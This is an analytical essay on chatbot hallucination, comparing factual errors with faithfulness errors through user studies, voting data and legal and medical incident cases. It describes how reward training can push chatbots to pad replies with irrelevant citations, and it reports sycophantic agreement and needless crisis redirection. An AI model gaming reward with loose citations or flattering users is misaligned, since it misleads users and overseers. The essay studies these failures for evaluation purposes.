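Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, proposed a more precise form of tolerance. A program would set aside the sentences that need no factual judgment before checking a reply, so that the check no longer penalizes opinions and sympathy. *TRUE* (2022) describes an earlier fact-checking task for dialogue that began by detecting whether a reply contained anything verifiable, and Ji and colleagues had already recommended the same step.

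Kamei and colleagues had crowd workers sort 1,317 sentences from FaithDial by asking three questions in order:

1. Does the sentence only express agreement, disagreement or feedback? If so, it needs no check (10.7% of sentences).
2. Does it provide new information? If not, it counts as a suggestion or advice and needs no check (8.4%).
3. Does everything in it come from the speaker's own opinions, feelings or experience? If so, it needs no check (41.0%). If not, it does (39.9%).

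Suppose a user mentions a rainy week at Loch Ness in Scotland, and the chatbot replies with the five sentences below.

| Sentence | Result of the three questions | Under the definitions used here |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh no, what bad luck!" | Feedback: no check | No error |
| "I think lochs look best in the rain." | Opinion: no check | No error |
| "I got soaked there myself last year." | Experience: no check | Factual error |
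| "You should swim in it next time!" | Advice: no check | No false claim, but the water is dangerously cold |
| "It's the deepest lake in Europe." | Information: check | Factual error, since several lakes are deeper |

The method rightly exempts the sympathy and the opinion from checking, and it selects the claim about depth to be checked. It misses the invented visit because the questions were written for human speakers, who usually have had the experiences they describe. It also exempts advice, which can be bad even when it contains no false statement.

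Automating the sorting adds mistakes. The best model, a version of Llama 2 trained for the task, sorted 88% of the test sentences correctly. Its published scores imply that it exempted 15 of the 133 sentences that needed a check. GPT-4, without special training, exempted 114 of the 133 and was no more accurate than a program that exempted everything. Current models would probably do better, but the labels are uncertain because all three crowd workers agreed on only 60% of the sentences.

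In one of Kamei and colleagues' test sentences, the speaker admits to not knowing something, says that bamboo grows faster than any other plant, and guesses that there is plenty of it. The trained model marked the sentence for checking. This counted as a mistake because crowd workers had labeled the sentence an opinion, even though it contains a checkable fact. Splitting replies into atomic claims before sorting them would settle such cases, because the claim about bamboo would be sorted separately.

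### Four hard cases

A companion chatbot might say that it grew up by the sea in Cornwall. If the user created this character or knows it is fictional, the childhood is part of a story. If the user takes it as a fact about the chatbot, it is a factual error. *Robots-Dont-Cry* (2022) treats utterances that falsely imply a human life as implicit deception, and distinguishes them from cases where someone directly asks a machine whether it is one and it does not admit it.

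The usual tests of such characters don't distinguish between the two situations. In the PersonaChat datasets that Ji and colleagues describe, each conversation comes with statements like "I am a high school teacher", and researchers test whether the chatbot keeps to them. This tests faithfulness, because the statements serve as a source. A chatbot that described an invented Cornish childhood with perfect consistency would pass, and the consistency would make the story more convincing to a user who believed it.

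Remembering what a user said, by contrast, helps both engagement and faithfulness. Suppose a user mentions being a vegetarian, and an hour later the chatbot writes "since you love steak". If the earlier message is still in the model's context, this is a faithfulness error. Ji and colleagues note that developers often cut old turns to fit a model's limits. If the message was cut, the model has no source to misreport, so the same sentence is a factual error about the user. Both errors annoy the user equally, but only the second is a reason to give the model a longer memory.

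Chatbots that store notes about their users can make errors at more stages. *HaluMem* (2025) tests three of these stages separately: extracting a memory from the conversation, updating it, and answering questions from it. A chatbot might record that a user who is fascinated by parrots owns one. If it later mentions "your parrot", the reply would be faithful to the note but false about the user, so a test that compared replies only with the notes would miss the error.

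Keeping to the context also gets harder in long conversations. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), people compared model-written and human-written replies at each turn. The model's ratings for maintaining context fell by about 0.02 points per turn relative to the human ratings. That is a small decline for any one turn, but it could add up for a companion chatbot that talks to the same person for months.

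Errors in medical advice are harder to excuse inside a role-play. A user may ask a chatbot to play an 18th-century ship's surgeon, who recommends bleeding for a fever. The surgeon can believe in bleeding, but the story doesn't change what bleeding does to a patient. If the user then asks, still in the story, how much paracetamol to give a feverish child, the answer has to be right in the real world. The chatbot can stay in character for the surgeon's opinions and step out of character to give the dose.

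The sorting method works badly when a chatbot claims personal experience. In one sentence from Kamei and colleagues' dataset, the speaker says their low back pain tends to ease within weeks if they rest. Crowd workers classed this as personal experience that needs no check, while the trained model classed it as needing one. The model's label is better for a chatbot, because a chatbot has no experience of back pain and a reader may take the sentence as medical advice.

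In the fourth case, small talk turns into a factual question, as when someone chatting about their garden asks whether foxgloves are poisonous to dogs. The argument for tolerance doesn't cover the answer, because the user wants information, not entertainment. But the preceding chat can affect accuracy. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 test questions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, in part because it sometimes directed users to crisis services instead of answering. Scores on the MASK honesty test, however, rose. A test made only of questions without such remarks would miss both effects.

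### One assistant for every use

Ji and colleagues compared tasks that separate systems performed at the time. One assistant now does them all, and users don't say when they switch tasks. A developer therefore can't justify a single tolerance for error by calling the chatbot "open-domain". Guessing the purpose of each conversation is not much safer, since a question about a poisonous plant like foxglove can come up in the middle of a chat about gardening.

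Tolerance for error can apply to each claim instead of to the whole conversation, so the software doesn't have to notice when the conversation changes purpose. It can leave "I think lochs look best in the rain" alone and check the depth of the loch in the same message. Shi and colleagues' experiments with instructions offer some support. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be warm at all times, its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it got its highest trivia score of the eight sets of instructions they tried. But none of the eight eliminated its tendency to agree with users. Even with the best of them, it sided with the user 89% of the time on a test of that tendency.

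This reply supports only part of the original argument. Greetings, opinions and agreed fiction need no source, and a faithfulness test shouldn't penalize them, but a false claim still counts as an error when it appears among jokes. Some sentences will remain hard to sort, and a developer has to decide whether to check too many or too few. Kamei and colleagues' trained model sent 22 of 184 exempt sentences to be checked needlessly and missed the 15 that needed checking. Checking every doubtful sentence would lead to more needless checks but fewer missed claims. It would also take more computation and, if the checker treats missing support as an error, wrongly mark some opinions as hallucinations.

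## What users notice, trust and reward

An error that a user catches usually does little damage, so which kind of error matters more depends partly on how often users catch each. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong opening year for a museum and links to a page with the right one. The user may miss the mistake, or may notice it, forgive it and keep using the chatbot. If offered two replies, the user may also prefer the one with the mistake, whether or not they noticed it, because it is longer or has more links. Of these outcomes, the last matters most to developers who train chatbots on people's choices.

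### Noticing a false answer

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American users of AI tools one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine, either correctly or incorrectly. The wrong gardening answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, although its soil should dry out between waterings. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day for labetalol, a blood pressure drug, when the usual starting dose is 100 mg twice a day. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of the right answers 3.78 on average and that of the wrong ones 3.63.

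With so many participants, that difference is unlikely to be luck, but it is tiny. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if people were guessing. People rated the medical answers lower than the others, but they were no better at telling right from wrong there, so they marked down right answers as much as wrong ones.

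Access to other sources helps users notice errors. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people each rate nine answers to questions from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Three of the answers were right, three had a minor error and three had a major one. One group saw only the answers, a second group also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third ran a search themselves. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

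| | Right answers | Minor errors | Major errors | The chatbot overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 3.55 |
| With search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 3.33 |

About nine in ten search results contained a correct answer, yet people who had these results still rated minor errors above the middle of the scale. Helping people check the answers made them like the chatbot less (last column), which is awkward for developers.

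People can do much better in a task built around spotting errors. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a brain-imaging experiment, 27 participants judged 120 items each and got 84% right. They recognized between 86% and 91% of the hallucinations, depending on the type, so they must have done worse on the accurate items and rejected some true statements. The items may have been easier to judge than a drug dose. People are also more alert during a laboratory task than when they ask a quick question about a houseplant.

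### Noticing a misreported source

A user normally has to compare a reply with its source to catch a faithfulness error, and few people open a cited page. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the search results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages. The researchers counted only the next page a person visited and only the first three sources, so the true share may be somewhat higher, but it would still be very low.

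An AI Overview is not a conversation, and many searches are too trivial to check. But in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, and the students also rarely clicked the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12%. The students' satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references were poor.

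People describe themselves as more careful than this. In a survey of 1,000 American users, Warren and colleagues found that about 95% reported checking AI answers at least some of the time, and reading the chatbot's sources was among the most common methods. Both findings can be true, because the 95% could include people who open only one link a month.

Citations raise users' trust in an answer even when they are invalid. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) gave 4,927 people AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and the increase was the same whether the links were valid or were broken or invented. This was true even though the links were clickable and people who had them clicked more and spent longer on the answers.

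Users who supply the source text don't have to follow a link to check an answer, but they still have to read the text closely. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes asking crowd workers to judge summaries and offering them a bonus for passing an attention check that was meant to be simple and visible. Only 24% passed, though two language models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, also did. Crowd workers have no stake in the text, so someone checking a summary of their own tenancy agreement would probably read more carefully.

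Even careful readers may miss a single bad sentence. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that when people label a whole summary, their labels tend to follow its average quality instead of its worst sentence. It examines summaries that people had labeled faithful although all five model judges flagged at least one sentence. Such disagreement doesn't prove the people wrong. In one collection of news summaries, people working sentence by sentence found a mix of faithful and unfaithful sentences in 28% of summaries, while the models found one in 14%. In another collection, people found a mix in 4% and the models in 47%. The human figures are based on about 25 summaries per collection.

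None of these experiments showed the same people both kinds of error, so nobody can yet compare the two catch rates directly. A fair test could use the museum page that misprints 1952 as 1962. The chatbot would tell one group "1962" (a factual error), a second "1952" (a faithfulness error) and a third "1972" (both). Everyone would be able to open the page with one click.

The first group could catch the error only from outside knowledge, the second only by opening the page, and the third in either way. Users may also discover a factual error by acting on it, for example when a snake plant they were told to water daily rots. A true claim with the wrong citation has no such effect, so the error may never be noticed unless someone opens the page. The premise that users miss faithfulness errors more often is therefore plausible for answers with web links, mainly because users so rarely click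 them. There is too little evidence to say whether it holds for answers about a user's own documents.

### Forgiving an error

After collecting the first ratings, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer they had seen was right. Among those who had also seen some sign of the chatbot's confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Before being told, people had trusted right answers barely more than wrong ones. Afterwards, by the same bell-curve calculation as before, a person who had seen a right answer would trust the chatbot more than one who had seen a wrong answer about 91% of the time.

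This helps to distinguish not noticing an error from forgiving it. If people had noticed the bad dose and not minded, the announcement would have changed little. But they minded a great deal, so they had been generous earlier mostly because they hadn't noticed it.

The drop reflects a first reaction to one answer from an unfamiliar chatbot, and people may be more lenient with a chatbot they have used for a year. In the survey, 81% of users recalled getting at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, and all of them still used some AI system at least monthly. But the survey excluded people who had given up on chatbots, so its sample is biased toward forgiving users.

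Users' memories are also a poor guide to how many errors they encountered. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants reported encountering hallucinations and 14% were unsure, including one who said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

Warren and colleagues revealed only whether an answer was true. We don't know whether people would be as angry about a true answer with a citation that doesn't support it, and they might well forgive it.

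### What votes reward

Search Arena was a public website for comparing chatbots that can search the web. A visitor typed a question, two anonymous models replied, and the visitor could vote for the better reply. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, collected over seven weeks from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact. The rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or a synthesis of several sources.

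To find out what went with winning, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning the results of paired contests into strengths. With a feature such as length added, it takes the form

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + β × (A's feature − B's feature).

The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning, after controlling for the general strength of the two models. Miroyan and colleagues normalized the differences, so one unit is a typical gap between two replies (on the usual scaling, one standard deviation), not one extra citation. With a coefficient of 0.29, a one-unit difference multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.29, or about 1.34. If the two replies are otherwise equal, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57%.

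| Feature of the reply | Coefficient | Chance of winning with one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.21 | 55% |
| Claims whose citation supports them | 0.29 | 57% |
| Claims whose citation is irrelevant | 0.27 | 57% |
| Claims whose citation contradicts them | Not significant | – |

The last three rows come from a smaller analysis of about 800 conversations, in which a language model split the replies into claims, read the cited pages and labeled each pair of claim and page. Supporting and irrelevant citations were almost equally associated with winning, so a reply that cited loosely related pages did about as well as one with the same number of good links.

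The coefficients are correlations, so voters may not be rewarding the irrelevant links themselves. A model that searches more widely may write better replies and also include more irrelevant links. The "irrelevant" label also covers everything from invented connections to inferences that go slightly beyond the page. Contradictions showed no effect, but the sample may contain too few of them to reveal a modest penalty.

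The votes also don't show whether voters noticed that a cited page was irrelevant. A voter might have opened the page, seen that it was irrelevant and voted for the reply anyway. Most voters probably never found out, because people rarely open cited pages.

### Why researchers voted differently

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) seems to contradict this. It analyzes votes on answers to scientific questions from two collections. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 by 31 annotators who have PhDs or are working toward them. The voters had access to the cited sources. The table shows how many percentage points a reply's chance of winning changes when it has one standard deviation more of each feature than its rival.

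| Feature of the reply | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of cited sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatches between text and reference list | – | −10.1 |

So these voters preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them, whereas Search Arena's voters preferred more. Part of the explanation is probably statistical. Hou and colleagues measured diversity by entropy,

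diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of a reply's citations that go to source i. Four citations to one paper score 0, and one citation to each of four papers scores 2. Citing each of those four papers three times also scores 2, but with 12 citations instead of four. Because the analysis holds diversity constant, the negative effect of number is largely a dislike of repetition. Search Arena's count doesn't separate new sources from repeated ones, so its voters may have liked the variety.

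The replies in SciArena and Search Arena also differed. In SciArena, both models worked from the same set of retrieved papers, so more citations did not mean more research. In Search Arena, one model won more often when it could read more of the search results, and models that could read more also cited more.

The two studies also had different voters. A researcher judging an answer in a familiar field, with the papers at hand, is better able to spot and penalize a useless reference than a casual website visitor. Because the studies differ in all of these ways at once, we can't tell from the votes how much each difference contributed.

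The penalty for mismatches is only weak evidence that experts check faithfulness. A mismatch here means a number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that no number in the text points to, and anyone can see either without opening a paper. The researchers punished visible carelessness. They might also have missed irrelevant citations like those in Search Arena, which are visible only to someone who reads the cited page.

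### From votes to training

Developers also use votes like these to train the reward models that score a chatbot's replies during training. Hou and colleagues point out that the people who collect the votes often don't specify criteria, especially for expert voters, and expect the reward model to learn them implicitly. A reward model trained this way will learn the voters' oversights as well as their judgment.

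An oversight alone isn't enough to reinforce an error. If voters miss a fault that has no connection with anything they like, it neither gains nor loses votes, and training has no reason to change it. The danger comes when the fault travels with something attractive. Suppose the chatbot can write a plain reply with three good citations, or the same reply with some irrelevant ones added:

1. Voters don't open the links, and the padded reply looks better researched. Taking Search Arena's coefficient at face value, it wins about 57% of the time.
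2. A reward model fitted to those votes gives the padded reply a score 0.27 higher.
3. Training pushes the chatbot toward the higher score.

The third step can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If k is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is

new odds of padding = old odds × exp(difference in score / k).

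With k = 1, a chatbot that originally padded half its replies would pad 57% of them, the same as the share of votes for padding. With k = 0.1, the odds of padding would rise by a factor of e^2.7, or about 15, and it would pad 94%. Training favors higher-scoring replies, so it can make padding more common than the votes for it. An irrelevant citation is also easier to produce than a supporting one, so padding is an easy way for the chatbot to raise its score.

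This is a calculation, and nobody has shown that a particular chatbot acquired its bad citations in this way. But there is direct evidence that citation preferences can pass into a model. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) had 402 people choose which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. People chose medical sentences over every other type, between 57% and 76% of the time. Ando and Harada then trained five models directly on about half of the choices. On the other half, agreement with people improved by 9% to 12% in three models and fell slightly in the other two. The training taught the models where people want a citation, without considering whether the cited page would support the sentence.

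Developers often use model judges in place of human voters, which may remove one of the few checks people do make. Hou and colleagues ran four model judges on the same comparisons and found that they did not penalize mismatched references as the human voters had. Deliberately inserting wrong years or scrambling titles in the reference lists lowered a judge's preference for a reply by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title led to the wrong paper, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. The judges could not open the links, so they largely missed an error that would mislead every reader who clicked.

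Skywork, the only one of the four judges trained specifically as a reward model, favored replies with fewer citations on SciArena, by 12.8 points per standard deviation. This is somewhat reassuring, because a chatbot trained on its scores would not be rewarded for padding its replies, at least with repeated references. The habits a chatbot learns depend on the particular reward model as well as on people's tastes.

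### Are popular chatbots less accurate?

Some evidence suggests that voters reward the wrong things, in which case the best-liked chatbots might be the least reliable. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm-toned models, described in the discussion of small talk, made more factual errors than the originals, although Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth was the cause. Voters in *Search Arena* preferred longer replies, which contain more claims that can be wrong. That preference was weaker for plain factual questions, where the coefficient for length fell by more than half, to 0.16.

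Other evidence suggests the opposite. When OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on human rankings, made-up content fell by about half. Miroyan and colleagues had visitors to a general chat site compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, and hid the citations so that the number of links couldn't sway votes. The 544 contests were about even, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the version without it and 245 ties. On factual questions, though, voters significantly preferred the version that had searched.

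In Search Arena itself, the version without search lost to opponents with search by 126 votes to 90, and again the gap was clearest on factual questions. Miroyan and colleagues didn't check which replies were true, but search greatly improves accuracy on short factual questions, so voters were probably favoring the more accurate replies. They may have been responding to the precise dates and figures that search tends to supply, in which case they might also have liked made-up ones that were equally precise.

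In these results, people reward what they can see, so their votes improve accuracy when it brings visible benefits, such as a current date or a specific name. Their votes are close to useless for catching faults that readers would have to follow a link to find, and this is a greater problem for faithfulness errors than for factual ones. The results therefore don't support a general rule that popularity and accuracy diverge.

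### What admitting doubt costs

Users notice when an answer expresses uncertainty, and they trust it less. Li and Aral highlighted parts of an AI-written answer to show how certain the model was, with orange for low certainty and green for high. The highlighting reduced trust and willingness to share the answer, even when it included both colors, and the drop was larger when all of it was orange.

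People don't agree on what confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users aged 16 to 29. Some took a figure such as 85% to be the chance that the answer was right, some took it to be the share of the answer that was right, and others thought it measured how closely the answer followed its source. If a chatbot reports a single confidence figure, one user may therefore read it as a measure of factual accuracy and another as a measure of faithfulness.

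Yona and colleagues expect honest hedging to earn trust, and the large experiment partly supports this. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.41 points after the announcement when the chatbot had signaled low confidence, and by 0.57 points when it had signaled high confidence. One interviewee explained the appeal of a warning: "at least I understood that it was low confidence and it was incorrect."

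But people usually vote before they learn whether an answer was right, so their votes reflect the immediate penalty for hedging but not its later benefit. In the same experiment, a low-confidence signal lowered the accuracy rating by 0.15 points compared with a high-confidence one, whether the answer was right or wrong. Being wrong lowered the rating by about the same amount, so a reward model trained on such ratings would give nearly the same score to a right answer with a hedge and a wrong answer without one.

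## Which kind of error does more harm

Two errors of the same kind can do very different amounts of harm. Ehud Reiter's *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* gives the example of a program that summarizes a doctor-patient conversation. If the summary wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the doctor may choose the wrong treatment, but if it wrongly reports that the patient's wife was vomiting, the patient's care probably won't change. Both statements are false and unsupported by the conversation, so they belong in the same cell of the two-by-two table, and an ordinary error rate counts them equally.

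Reiter concludes that a system with more errors can be the better one. Suppose program A makes 20 errors per 100 summaries, one of which could hurt a patient, while program B makes 10, five of which could. A clinic should choose A. Evaluators in some fields already grade errors by severity. One method for judging translations, for example, labels each error major, minor or neutral.

Doctors also report errors of varying severity. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* describes an August 2025 survey of British general practitioners, 141 of whom used AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes. Of these users, 45 reported errors often or always, but only 20 reported errors with significant or critical implications.

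### Documented cases

The best-known invented citations come from *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury lawsuit against an airline. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court challenged them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In 2023 the court imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered the lawyers to write to every judge falsely named as an author, according to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. The judge attached one fake opinion to his own ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, then briefly carried the fake opinion's full text, with links to other fake cases.

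Invented cases mostly waste time and money. A New York judge quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) warned that both the court and the opposing side lose out this way. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who cite invented cases still win because they were right on the merits. The stakes can be higher in criminal justice. In 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the precedent came from an AI answer produced during a web search.

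The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a false statement ChatGPT made about him. A journalist had pasted parts of a legal complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately, according to the ruling quoted by AEI, a think tank. He then gave it a link to the complaint, which it could not open. ChatGPT falsely wrote that Walters had been "defrauding and embezzling funds" from a gun-rights group, the ABA Journal reported. An accusation like that could end a career, but the journalist admitted he hadn't believed it. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) lists that admission and ChatGPT's warnings about inaccuracy among the court's reasons for dismissing the claim.

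After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt believed the reply, which linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

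It is easy to find chatbots misreporting news articles in tests, but hard to connect those errors to a victim. Journalists in the EBU study found that Perplexity invented two quotations about a strike in Birmingham, but they did not track what happened to anyone who read the quotations. The closest legal cases are two related lawsuits, described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), which allege that AI summaries overstated the accusations in published documents. A reader could confirm such a faithfulness error by comparing the summary with the document, without knowing whether the accused person had done anything wrong.

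*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes the clearest case of harm from a misread medical record. A London patient in his twenties had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but an AI summary in his file recorded chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes. He was then invited to a diabetic eye screening. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test. A health service representative blamed human error, saying that a member of staff had noticed the mistake but then saved the wrong version.

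AI scribes can do similar damage by dropping a single word. One scribe left "null" out of the test result "null demyelination", so a patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* also describes a scribe that left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription. That omission is neither a factual error nor a faithfulness error under the definitions used here, but it could leave the patient without medicine.

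Bad medical advice can also reach people who have no doctor's note to compare it with. Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) describes an AI Overview that told pancreatic cancer patients to avoid fatty food, the opposite of standard advice. Specialists thought that following this advice could increase patients' risk of dying.

The table classifies these cases.

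| Case | Most likely label | What could change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Invented decisions in *Mata* | Factual error | Little, because there was no text to misreport |
| The prosecutor's invented precedent | Factual error | Both errors, if the AI answer credited the case to a page it had fetched |
| The embezzlement claim about Walters | Factual error | Both errors, if the sections pasted earlier count as the source |
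| Air Canada's refund policy | Factual error | Both errors, if the chatbot had the linked page in its input |
| Perplexity's invented quotations | Both errors | Little, because the cited articles did not contain them |
| Overstated accusations in the libel suits | Faithfulness error, if the allegations are right | Both errors, if the added accusations are also false |
| The London patient's record | Both errors | Factual error only, if the tool had received the wrong document |
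| The missing "null" | Both errors | Little, if the test result was right |
| Diet advice for pancreatic cancer | Factual error | Both errors, if the cited pages gave the standard advice |

Most of the disputes are about what text the model was given, and the person harmed usually can't find that out. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt, the customer, would have lost the same money whether the error was one of fact or of faithfulness, but the airline would need to know which it was before it could fix the fault.

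The table contains no confirmed case of a pure faithfulness error, meaning a true claim credited to a source that doesn't support it. This weakens the argument that faithfulness errors do more harm because people rely on chatbots to read their contracts and medical letters. A chatbot that misstates a contract's notice period also says something false about the user's obligations, and one that misstates an accurate medical letter says something false about the patient. These errors are serious, but they are both factual errors and faithfulness errors, so someone who thinks factual errors matter more can cite them too.

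Pure faithfulness errors can still do harm. A lawyer who states the law correctly but cites a decision that doesn't support it may lose credibility, and the judge may reject a sound argument. Barrister Magazine's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* lists a related fault, correct statements of law backed by invented cases. That fault counts here as a factual error, though some evaluators would call it a faithfulness error because the support is missing.

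### What incident collections count

The largest collection covers courts, where Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material.

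Even within one country, the count depends on who compiles it. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had flagged 889 decisions for suspect citations and Westlaw had flagged 797. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

Collections of other harms are far smaller. By The Volokh Conspiracy's count, the two suits over summaries were the eighth and ninth American claims of libel by AI. Healthwatch, the English patient watchdog, received 44 stories for its report on AI scribes, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), all from people who chose to send them in. Those stories are enough to show that errors get past clinicians, but not to show how often.

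Invented court cases look like the main danger in these totals, but they are also the easiest errors to expose. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, a small analysis of 342 cases from Charlotin's data, found invented cases or citations in 91% of them. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that a free lookup tool can catch a nonexistent case, whereas catching a misstated one requires reading the decision carefully.

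Automated checkers have the same bias. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), GPT-5 with search tools caught 84% of misrepresented court decisions but only 18% of wrong page references. It caught every nonexistent citation, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*.

Suppose lawyers file 100 briefs that each cite an invented case and 100 that each misstate a real one. If courts expose 60 of the invented cases and 10 of the misstatements, a database of the exposed errors will contain six times as many invented cases, even though both errors were equally common. In court, opponents also have a reason to look for mistakes, and judges publish what they find. Someone who follows bad diet advice at home has no such checks and may never connect a later illness with the chatbot.

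The totals also lack a denominator. In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park examined millions of American filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations. About 6% were defective across all years, including those before lawyers used generative AI. They caution that it is very hard to distinguish hallucinations from human mistakes at this scale, so they could have missed a modest increase.

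People misreport sources too, so some of the harm would have happened without AI. Healthwatch notes that nobody yet knows whether AI scribes make more mistakes than clinicians writing their own notes. Journalists also make mistakes. When researchers at Deakin University asked ChatGPT for six literature reviews, it invented 35 of 176 references, and 64 of the real ones contained errors. Mallett (2025) counted all 99 as fabrications in the headline *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*, although many of the 64 had only a wrong date, page number or link.

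A falling count is hard to interpret for the same reasons. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the decline mostly to better models. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had found no steady improvement up to late 2025. On the same 92 drafting prompts, GPT-5.1 invented or misnamed 6.6% of its cases, compared with 1.2% for the best versions of GPT-4o from 2024. Models released since then may have improved, or lawyers may be checking more carefully that cases exist while still missing subtler errors.

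### A worked ranking

Because no collection gives the average harm of each kind of error, a ranking has to combine separate estimates:

expected harm = errors per 1,000 answers × share that users miss × average severity of an error.

This is the earlier formula for harm, with the missed share written directly. Suppose one chatbot answers from memory and another searches the web first. The figures below are invented, and a severity of 1 might stand for a few wasted minutes.

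| Chatbot and error | Errors per 1,000 answers | Share missed | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, purely factual | 50 | 0.6 | 3 | 90 |
| Memory, purely faithfulness | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 16 |
| Search, purely factual | 15 | 0.6 | 3 | 27 |
| Search, purely faithfulness | 45 | 0.8 | 2 | 72 |

The chatbot that answers from memory can still make faithfulness errors, because it may misreport the earlier conversation or a text the user pasted in. Factual errors do more harm in that chatbot, by 90 to 16, while faithfulness errors do more harm in the one that searches, by 72 to 27. Both chatbots make 60 errors, and each kind of error is missed as often and is as severe in one chatbot as in the other, so the more harmful kind differs only because the mix of errors does.

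Many chatbots search before only some of their answers. If a chatbot behaves like the one that searches for a share s of its answers, its factual errors do 90 − 63s units of harm and its faithfulness errors do 16 + 56s. The two are equal when s is about 0.62. At 0.4, the rough share of ChatGPT messages estimated earlier to come with a source, factual errors would do about 65 units of harm and faithfulness errors about 38.

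### Errors of both kinds

Errors that are both false and unfaithful need a separate row, or they will be counted twice. Suppose the searching chatbot also makes 25 of them per 1,000 answers. A user can catch one either by knowing the truth or by comparing the reply with the source. If the two checks are independent, users miss 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of these errors, or 12. With a severity of 3, they add 36 units of harm, for a total of 135. Counting them as both factual and faithfulness errors would raise the total to 171.

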